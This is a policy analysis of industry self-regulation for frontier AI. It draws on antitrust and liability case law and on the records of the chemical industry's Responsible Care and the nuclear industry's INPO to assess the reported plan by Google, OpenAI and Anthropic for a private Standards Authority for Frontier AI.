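A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the committee's chairman, who was part of the plan, wrote a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers.

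The Supreme Court held the society liable because the committee members had appeared to speak with its authority, even though its leadership had not approved the scheme and it had gained nothing from it. Thomas wants AI developers to lend staff to the committees that would draft an AI body's rules. This would bring in expertise, but the body could be liable if one of those employees used the body's name against a competitor of the developer.

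*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which often becomes law. A manufacturer of plastic pipes for electrical wiring proposed that the code permit them. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, where it failed 394 to 390.

The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. Developers who packed a meeting of an AI standards body would probably have no more protection from antitrust law than the steel companies did.

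Antitrust law is less useful against subtler influence. A large developer could sincerely support expensive tests that also kept out rivals. Tests costing $5 million would hardly affect a company that spends billions on computing, but they would use up a tenth of the money of a start-up that had raised $50 million. Thomas would let the government supervisor decide which companies the rules cover, and would give independent members a majority on the board. These measures seem more likely to prevent such problems than a lawsuit years later.

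### Limited antitrust protection

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a body's standards work instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If the body notifies the antitrust authorities within 90 days of starting the work, it generally has to pay a successful plaintiff only for actual losses, instead of three times that amount.

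To qualify for the act's protection, the body must write its standards through an open, balanced process based on consensus, with a right of appeal. A closed group of three developers would struggle to meet those conditions. The act protects only the standards organisation, not the companies that take part in it, and it doesn't cover agreements to set prices or divide up markets.

Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act for broader protection until Congress passes a new law. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers to form an early version of the private regulator. The act gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under such an agreement. The federal government used the act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

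The legal defence applies only if the agreement helps to provide for national defence and the attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose. An agreement on testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons could plausibly qualify, but a general code of good behaviour for chatbots probably couldn't. Because the agreement is voluntary, developers can refuse to join. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

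### Whether victims can sue a certifier

A certifier that carelessly approves a dangerous product can sometimes be liable to people who never hired it. Many American courts apply a rule to anyone who takes on work necessary to protect others. Under this rule, the certifier may have to pay for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over a safety duty the manufacturer owed, or if people relied on its work.

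In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a negligence claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a jury's finding that the association was 30% responsible for a patient catching HIV from a transfusion. The association wrote standards for blood banks and inspected them, and in 1984 it did not require the indirect tests that might have revealed infected blood. An AI standards body could face a similar claim if it ignored warnings while the science was still uncertain.

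Purely financial losses are harder to recover than losses from physical injury. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for carelessly certifying a company's accounts, partly because an almost unlimited number of people might rely on them. The court still allowed claims of fraud against accountants. A patient injured after an attack on a hospital's computers might therefore have a better claim against an AI certifier than a bank that lost money in a similar attack would.

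Either of them would also have to show that a careful test would have prevented the harm. That could be difficult if the developer had changed the model or the attacker had used a new technique. A certifier can limit its liability by stating exactly which version it tested and for which risks. Its contract can limit the developer's claims against it, but usually not those of an injured stranger.

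### Whether a certificate should protect the developer

Without a special law, a certificate helps a developer in court but doesn't guarantee a win. Following an industry standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that the standard was too low. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't supply radios either.

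Congress or a state could make a certificate a stronger defence. This would give developers a good reason to seek testing and a clearer idea of what the law expected of them, but it would also increase the pressure on the certifier. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of facing a $10 billion judgment, a certificate that blocked the claim would be worth about $100 million a year, ten times the future income at stake for the tester in the earlier example of a softened report. Victims would also lose their compensation if the certifier had made a mistake.

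Medical devices offer a comparison. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared because it was similar to an older one. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. In 2008 the Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the agency's full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours. A brief private test of an AI model should not give its developer the protection from lawsuits that full approval gives a device maker, especially when the government has examined neither the model nor the certifier's work.

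A more cautious law could cap damages instead of abolishing them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve antiterrorism technology, which limits the seller's liability for a terrorist attack to the insurance the department requires it to carry. An AI law could set a similar cap for the specific version and risks that a certifier tested, and remove it if the developer withheld evidence. Accident victims would still receive some compensation, and the developer's insurer would have a reason to check the certifier's work.

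## What industry self-regulation achieves without government enforcement

Without legal powers, a voluntary body has to persuade its members to do things that cost them money. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each tried self-regulation after a disaster. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, did not measurably reduce its members' pollution and may have made it worse. The nuclear industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has a much better reputation, but its members also answer to a federal regulator that can shut down their reactors.

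### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so careful companies shared the blame with careless ones.

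The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company should organise but let the company decide what results to aim for. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say by how much, so a company could in principle have complied with a trivial reduction, such as using less paper in its offices.

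Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Partly because of antitrust law, the association relied mainly on meetings instead, where companies that were behind could get advice or be embarrassed in front of their peers.

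### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and compared this with each facility's actual emissions.

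Chemical firms that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than similar firms. From 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but the speed-up in reductions came mostly from non-members. By one of King and Lenox's estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, compared with about two for members.

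This might reflect the kind of firm that joined more than the effect of the programme, so King and Lenox also examined whether firms' performance changed after they joined or left. They found no statistically significant effect, but the test was weak because few firms had done either. They were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) takes a different approach to separating the effect of Responsible Care from a plant's own reasons for joining. It uses data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Its main method relies on the fact that a company usually joins with all its plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining requires less extra work, so the company is more likely to join. Its plant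 in Louisiana then becomes a member too, although nothing there has changed. The study uses differences in membership that arise this way to estimate the programme's effect. The method assumes that the clean-up in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana, which the researchers could check only indirectly.

The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found that pollution relative to plant size rose by 7% to 9%, but only in some calculations. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

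Membership could plausibly increase pollution by reducing outside pressure. King and Lenox suggest that it works like insurance, because a company accused of carelessness can point to its membership, and outsiders can't easily tell that company from a cleaner member.

The results for accidents were better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two researchers found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was about a fifth as large. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts press coverage, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. AI developers might likewise cooperate more readily to prevent a spectacular failure than to reduce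 everyday harm to other people.

### Outside certification and the industry's reply

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify its members. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013). Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and plants to check that it has a management system and is making progress. The association modelled the scheme on the ISO 14001 environmental standard, and neither one limits emissions.

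In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared changes in emissions at members' and non-members' plants after certification began. They found no discernible effect across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. These results can't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. The audits may also have had less to add, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

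The industry replied to the early research that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative pointed out that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that the programme now included a mandatory security scheme with outside verification. This was a fair objection to studies of the 1990s, but the later research on certification weakens it.

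The industry also cites its safety figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recorded injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. The council describes them as five times safer than manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events, such as major leaks, over the same period.

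These are real improvements if the figures are right, but the comparisons don't separate the programme's effect from the size and type of company that joins. They also concern safety, while most of the critical studies measured pollution. On pollution, the council's own *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) showed a 2% increase in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The council noted that the number of facilities reporting such pollutants had risen 14%.

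### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO's budget is about $110 million, 11 times what Congress gives the federal AI testing centre, and most of it comes from members' dues. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from utilities, and expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

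An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. A full review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, who examine areas such as maintenance, fire protection and training and watch the operators deal with a simulated emergency. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, presents the findings to the utility's chief executive, and later checks whether the utility has fixed the problems. Members may not share the reports with outsiders, so the public doesn't learn a plant's score.

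Other chief executives do hear about poor performance. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes compulsory meetings where the heads of poorly performing plants explained to their peers what had gone wrong and how they would improve. Michael Morris, who then chaired the utility American Electric Power, said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

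INPO's evaluations also have financial consequences, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, which looks for problems that could affect a member's insurability. If a utility doesn't respond to INPO's concerns, INPO can take them to the utility's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend its membership.

The NRC can also act on what INPO finds. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC in turn relies on INPO's system for accrediting training programmes. Five-member panels decide on accreditation, and three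 members of each panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

### What the nuclear safety record can show

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010, that figure had been above 90% for three years. INPO also reports fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling research from MIT that found INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns.

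It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly all firms in an industry join a programme at about the same time, there is no comparable group of outsiders. Over the same decades, the NRC tightened its rules, and changes in the electricity market gave many utilities more reason to keep their reactors running. INPO also keeps its scores secret, so most researchers cannot test whether they predict trouble.

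Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, and serious accidents are too rare to be a good one. The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, a period of about 4,500 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors over about 45 years). If the true risk were one such accident in 1,500 reactor-years, the expected number would be three, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. A risk that high is therefore unlikely, but the record is too short to reliably distinguish a risk of one in 5,000 reactor-years from one in 50,000.

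INPO's inspections haven't prevented every serious problem. In 2003 INPO began a new series of reviews after leaks corroded parts of reactor cooling systems. But the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He was also using the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections, so he had some reason to praise INPO.

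### Four conditions for voluntary self-regulation

The two programmes differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes, through public opinion | Yes, and regulation limited competition between utilities |
| Outsiders inspect each firm | Companies assessed themselves, with voluntary peer checks from 1996 | Teams visit about every two years |
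| Expulsion hurts | A company could sell chemicals without belonging | Suspension could alarm the insurer and the regulator |
| The government can step in | Pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes | The NRC can shut down a reactor |

Two cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The best clue is that Responsible Care added outside audits without making penalties much stronger, and researchers found no clear improvement. Andrew King, first author of the King and Lenox study, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need impartial checks. UL's inspections likewise mattered because insurers and local codes gave manufacturers a reason to pass them.

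### Shared losses among AI developers

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are to some extent exposed to one another's accidents, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. Suppose such a disaster would cost each of five developers $10 billion, and one developer could take a precaution that reduced its probability by one percentage point. The precaution would be worth $100 million to that developer and $500 million to all five. If it cost $200 million, the developer would have no financial reason to take it alone, but the group would gain by requiring it and sharing the cost.

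Rivalry weakens this incentive. If the responsible developer's customers switched to its rivals and each rival gained $6 billion in new business, a rival's net loss would be only $4 billion, and the same precaution would be worth $40 million to it. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, other developers could keep selling theirs. Nuclear utilities had less to gain from a competitor's troubles, which probably made it easier for them to share information and criticise one another.

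### Inspection, expulsion and government pressure

An organisation with INPO's budget should be able to inspect a handful of AI developers. Staffing the inspections would be harder. INPO borrows many of its experts from other utilities, but a frontier developer would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study its unreleased models, even under a rule like INPO's against using information for competitive advantage. An AI body would therefore need more permanent staff, or experts from universities and nonprofits.

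Copying INPO's secrecy would also be risky. INPO's confidential reports supplement the NRC's inspection reports, which the public can read. In AI, the federal centre has largely stopped publishing its findings, so if a private body kept its own confidential, hospitals and banks would have little information for judging AI systems.

Expulsion from an industry body would do an AI developer little harm at present. It doesn't need to belong to one to sell a model, and its insurance is small compared with its possible losses. The body that AI companies are planning would also have little power to punish members by expelling them, unless large buyers, cloud providers or insurers required membership. If it expelled a developer, it would also lose access to that company's models, perhaps when it had most reason to worry about them.

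The threat of government action against AI developers is stronger than the one behind Responsible Care's codes but less dependable than the NRC's. The US government acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but no US agency has to act when a private tester finds a dangerous model. A private body's warning might have more effect in the EU, where the European Commission can restrict a model's sale.

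Even in the nuclear industry, this pressure isn't guaranteed. Camacho reports that the White House has directed the NRC to reduce its oversight resources and do more licensing. If the NRC relies more on INPO while inspecting less itself, it may weaken one of the reasons utilities take INPO seriously.

### Developers who stay outside

INPO is having trouble recruiting new companies. According to Camacho, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. An INPO executive told Gallier that developers also worry about their intellectual property, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. AI start-ups could raise both objections, and they would have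 less reputation to lose than established developers.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after the Chernobyl accident, serves foreign nuclear companies. INPO runs the association's Atlanta centre, which works with plants in countries including Canada, Romania and South Africa and with some in China. Politics has limited this cooperation. US export controls have reduced what INPO can share, and several utilities moved from the association's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. An international AI body would probably face similar restrictions, since governments regard frontier models as strategically important.

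Foreign competition is also more direct in AI. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model the day it comes out, whereas an American utility can't quickly replace its reactor with a Chinese one. If members of an American body delayed their releases for testing, some customers might switch to a developer that did no such tests. American models' lead allows some time for testing, but if it is only four to six months, as the federal centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggested, a one-month delay would use up a sixth to a quarter of it.

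## The AI companies' plan for their own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. They first wanted the federal government to supervise it but turned to a purely private version after a White House plan stalled. As reported, SAFA, unlike FINRA, would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor like the SEC.

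### From a supervised regulator to a private one

One early plan for an AI self-regulatory organisation (SRO) came from outside the companies. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, April 2026) argued that competition was pushing developers to neglect safety. Thomas cited Anthropic, which had dropped a guarantee about new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under his plan, Congress would make every frontier developer join one SRO, so that companies would no longer lose customers to less careful competitors. A new federal agency would have the final say over the SRO's rules and penalties.

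In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's paper adopted the FINRA structure and called the new body a "FARO", according to Thomas. Under its proposal, the rules would also cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals of theirs.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the idea prominent on July 14. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a federally overseen body that would receive models up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit them voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios in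 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted most of the board members to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

His rivals praised the essay but did not all want the same thing. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his plan with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Altman preferred an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

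The government seemed receptive. On July 17 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay, what tests the regulator would use or what the SEC would do. Thomas objected that the SEC, despite its long experience supervising SROs, lacked the technical staff and secure facilities to judge a model's hacking or biological abilities.

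A draft executive order for an AI SRO then circulated inside the administration. By late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In *US still pinning down AI approach*, Hess (2026) reported that the White House was still working out its approach and was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, gives the most detailed explanation of the delay, which it attributes to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

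Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. The body does not appear to have launched publicly by early December.

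### What SAFA would do

OpenAI's statement makes it fairly certain that the project exists. The details are less certain, because they come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
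- set qualifications for independent auditors

The third task could be the most useful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. If a company has promised to "test thoroughly for cyber risks", SAFA could specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and what result should delay a release. But the founders would have to agree on numbers they have so far avoided setting individually.

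SAFA would also develop the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Its working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The federal testing centre already does some of this work, but some members doubt that the centre has the resources for increasingly complex tests. They would like SAFA to supplement the centre's tests, but nobody has worked out how the two bodies would divide the testing.

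The working group has discussed several possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the other candidates had not heard from the group when The Information published its story.

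Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano of the federal testing centre, who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 李. Both know the subject well, but METR might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano has ties to a company that SAFA would assess. SAFA would need clear rules about when an adviser must stay out of a decision.

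A more basic problem is who would appoint the leaders, a question that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises about such private watchdogs. If the three founders choose the first board, its members may owe their positions to the companies they are supposed to check, even if none has worked for a developer.

The published accounts do not explain how SAFA would raise money. If it cost $110 million a year, as the nuclear industry's INPO does, and the founders split this equally, each would pay about $37 million. They could easily afford this, but any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. SAFA's membership rules are also undecided. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

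The White House wants developers to hire outside auditors by December 31, probably before SAFA has decided which auditors are qualified.

### The developers who are missing

Meta is the most important company known to be absent. The working group does not expect SAFA's first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The reports name only three founders, so Microsoft and xAI are also missing for now. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, praised Hassabis's plan in July, but that plan included government oversight, which SAFA lacks.

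Chinese developers are missing as well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three days after Hassabis's essay, and Claims Journal described it as a rival to more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials sped up their work on rules for American developers after the model's release.

These gaps make it harder for SAFA to achieve its main purpose. Suppose the three founders agree to spend an extra month testing every new model, while Meta, xAI and Moonshot release theirs immediately. The founders would no longer need to worry about one another, but each would still have the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its guarantee. The agreement would probably last longer if the outsiders' models stayed clearly behind.

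### The record of the Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already belong to a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. They founded it with Microsoft in 2023 to promote safety research, standards and independent evaluations, and to develop good practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI was a member, Thomas found, so the Forum covers more of the industry than SAFA would at first.

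The Forum has mostly produced shared knowledge. It has published technical reports, including the 2025 one on outside assessments. It also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This work has some value, since a developer that learns about a new jailbreak from a competitor can fix its own model before an attacker tries it there.

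The Frontier Model Forum lists three mandates: identifying good practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping people share information. None of these is to judge its members. There is no well-known case of the Forum declaring a member's model unsafe or penalising a company for breaking a promise. Members may criticise one another in private, but that doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy a model.

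Thomas called the Forum a "proto-SRO" and wanted Congress to build on it by adding legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The founders of SAFA would add none of these, but they would give the new body some tasks that the Forum's mandates do not mention, notably approving auditors and deciding which models need assessment. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that this would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

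### Four designs compared

A more independent design appeared in July in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer; Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser; and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Their design would separate three jobs that the other designs tend to combine.

An organisation without industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing software, which an engineering group such as MLCommons could maintain. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology could contribute its knowledge of civil rights. Developers would sign multiyear agreements that tied their funding to model access,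 including access to unreleased models, so they could not quietly withdraw either.

The table uses Thomas's revised plan from July. In his April version, developers paid fees directly and each had a seat on the board. He later replaced the fees with a charge on computing providers, and the guaranteed seats with elected ones.

| Design | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Who can block a release | Who supervises |
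|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories on security risks, and help from outside auditors | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later a model would need to pass before US deployment | The federal government; no agency named |
| Thomas | The SRO's technical staff, with experts on loan from developers | Separate enforcement staff at the SRO | Computing providers, who pass on the cost | The SRO, through compulsory tests, with the supervisor handling major violations | A new Commerce Department body built around the federal testing centre |
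| Nguyen and colleagues | A standards group without industry money sets the specifications | Public-interest institutions and independent evaluators | Non-industry sources for specifications; developers for shared tools | Nobody named | No agency named; allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats |
| SAFA as reported | SAFA would set the testing standards | Outside testers, and possibly SAFA | Not reported | Nobody, as far as is known | No government body |

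Nguyen and colleagues deal best with conflicts of interest, but they do not say who would provide the non-industry money or what would happen if a model failed. They also want the body to describe its early results as provisional, because the science of testing is still immature. Describing them this way is honest, but provisional results would be a weak basis for blocking a product.

Thomas describes enforcement in the most detail. If the SRO neglected a risk, the supervisor could ask it for a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the response was inadequate. His plan would take the longest to implement fully because it needs a new law.

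### A disputed test under SAFA

Suppose SAFA opens in January 2027 and one of its founding companies finishes a new model in March. SAFA's benchmarks show that the model is capable enough to need an assessment, and the company hires an auditor that SAFA has approved. Whether the company or SAFA would choose the auditor is still an open question.

Under SAFA's standard, any model that completes more than 20 of 50 hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. The auditor finds that this model completes 23, but the developer disputes the result on two grounds.

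The developer first argues that the model exceeded the limit by chance. A model with a long-run completion rate of 38%, slightly below the 40% limit, would complete 23 or more of 50 tasks about 15% of the time. The auditor could reduce this doubt by testing the model on 200 new tasks. The developer also objects that the auditor tested the model without the filters that customers will get. More data can't resolve this objection, because it concerns what the standard should measure, so somebody has to rule on it.

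Under Thomas's plan, the two sides would first try to reach a settlement that fixed the problem. If they failed, the SRO would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. This could take months, but everyone would know that the court's decision was final.

Nobody has reported a comparable procedure for SAFA. If its board decided the matter, representatives of the other two founders could be too harsh, because a delay would help their sales, or too lenient, because their own models would be next. If they ordered the developer to wait, the agreement between rivals could also create antitrust problems.

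The developer could release the model while the argument continued. SAFA might then withdraw its approval, publish the failed result if its contract allowed, or expel the company. The Commerce Department could step in but would not have to. Whether the release had any consequences would depend largely on customers and insurers.

The founders could fix part of this before the launch. For instance, each could sign a contract that sent disputes to three experts with no ties to any developer, gave them ten days to decide and required SAFA to publish the outcome. The contract would not force anyone to delay a release, but a company that ignored the decision would have to explain itself publicly.

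### The case for going ahead

The companies have a reasonable argument that waiting for the federal government could leave frontier models without any common outside test for years. Three companies can adopt a shared standard without an act of Congress and revise it quickly. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about once a quarter, while a normal ISO standard takes up to three years.

The AI companies also have people who understand the models. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost around $1 million a year each, so the $10 million that Congress gives the federal testing centre would pay for about ten. A private body could offer such salaries and borrow specialists from its members.

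The government's recent behaviour strengthens the companies' case. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating with no established procedure, according to Axios. Hoping to avoid similar treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Both companies considered the interventions excessive. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits. He prefers this approach to a regulator under White House control.

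But SAFA could not prevent another such intervention, and a model that passed every SAFA test could still face export controls. The companies would gain more certainty only if officials trusted SAFA's results, and officials would have little reason to trust them if the founders controlled SAFA's board. However, the White House asked the companies to agree on standards first, which suggests that it is somewhat willing to consider them.

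If Zuckerberg and Huang did help to stop the executive order, the industry is also partly responsible for Washington's failure to act. Neither runs a company that is founding SAFA, but a working SAFA could make it easier for opponents of regulation to argue that a law is unnecessary. It could also make a law easier to write, because Congress could start from standards that had already been tested.

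### The critics' case

The most obvious criticism of SAFA is that it could not make anyone comply. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea, as Stan reports. Amodei and Hassabis had themselves asked for tests that could eventually keep a model off the market.

SAFA's supporters can reply that it needn't remain voluntary. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could buy only from developers that follow approved SRO standards, which would give the standards some force without a new regulator. But he wants the government's testing centre to approve the standards first, and the reported plan for SAFA has no such step. Private buyers could also insist on SAFA's tests. Judging by the chemical industry's experience, safety will probably improve little until someone outside the group applies this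 kind of pressure.

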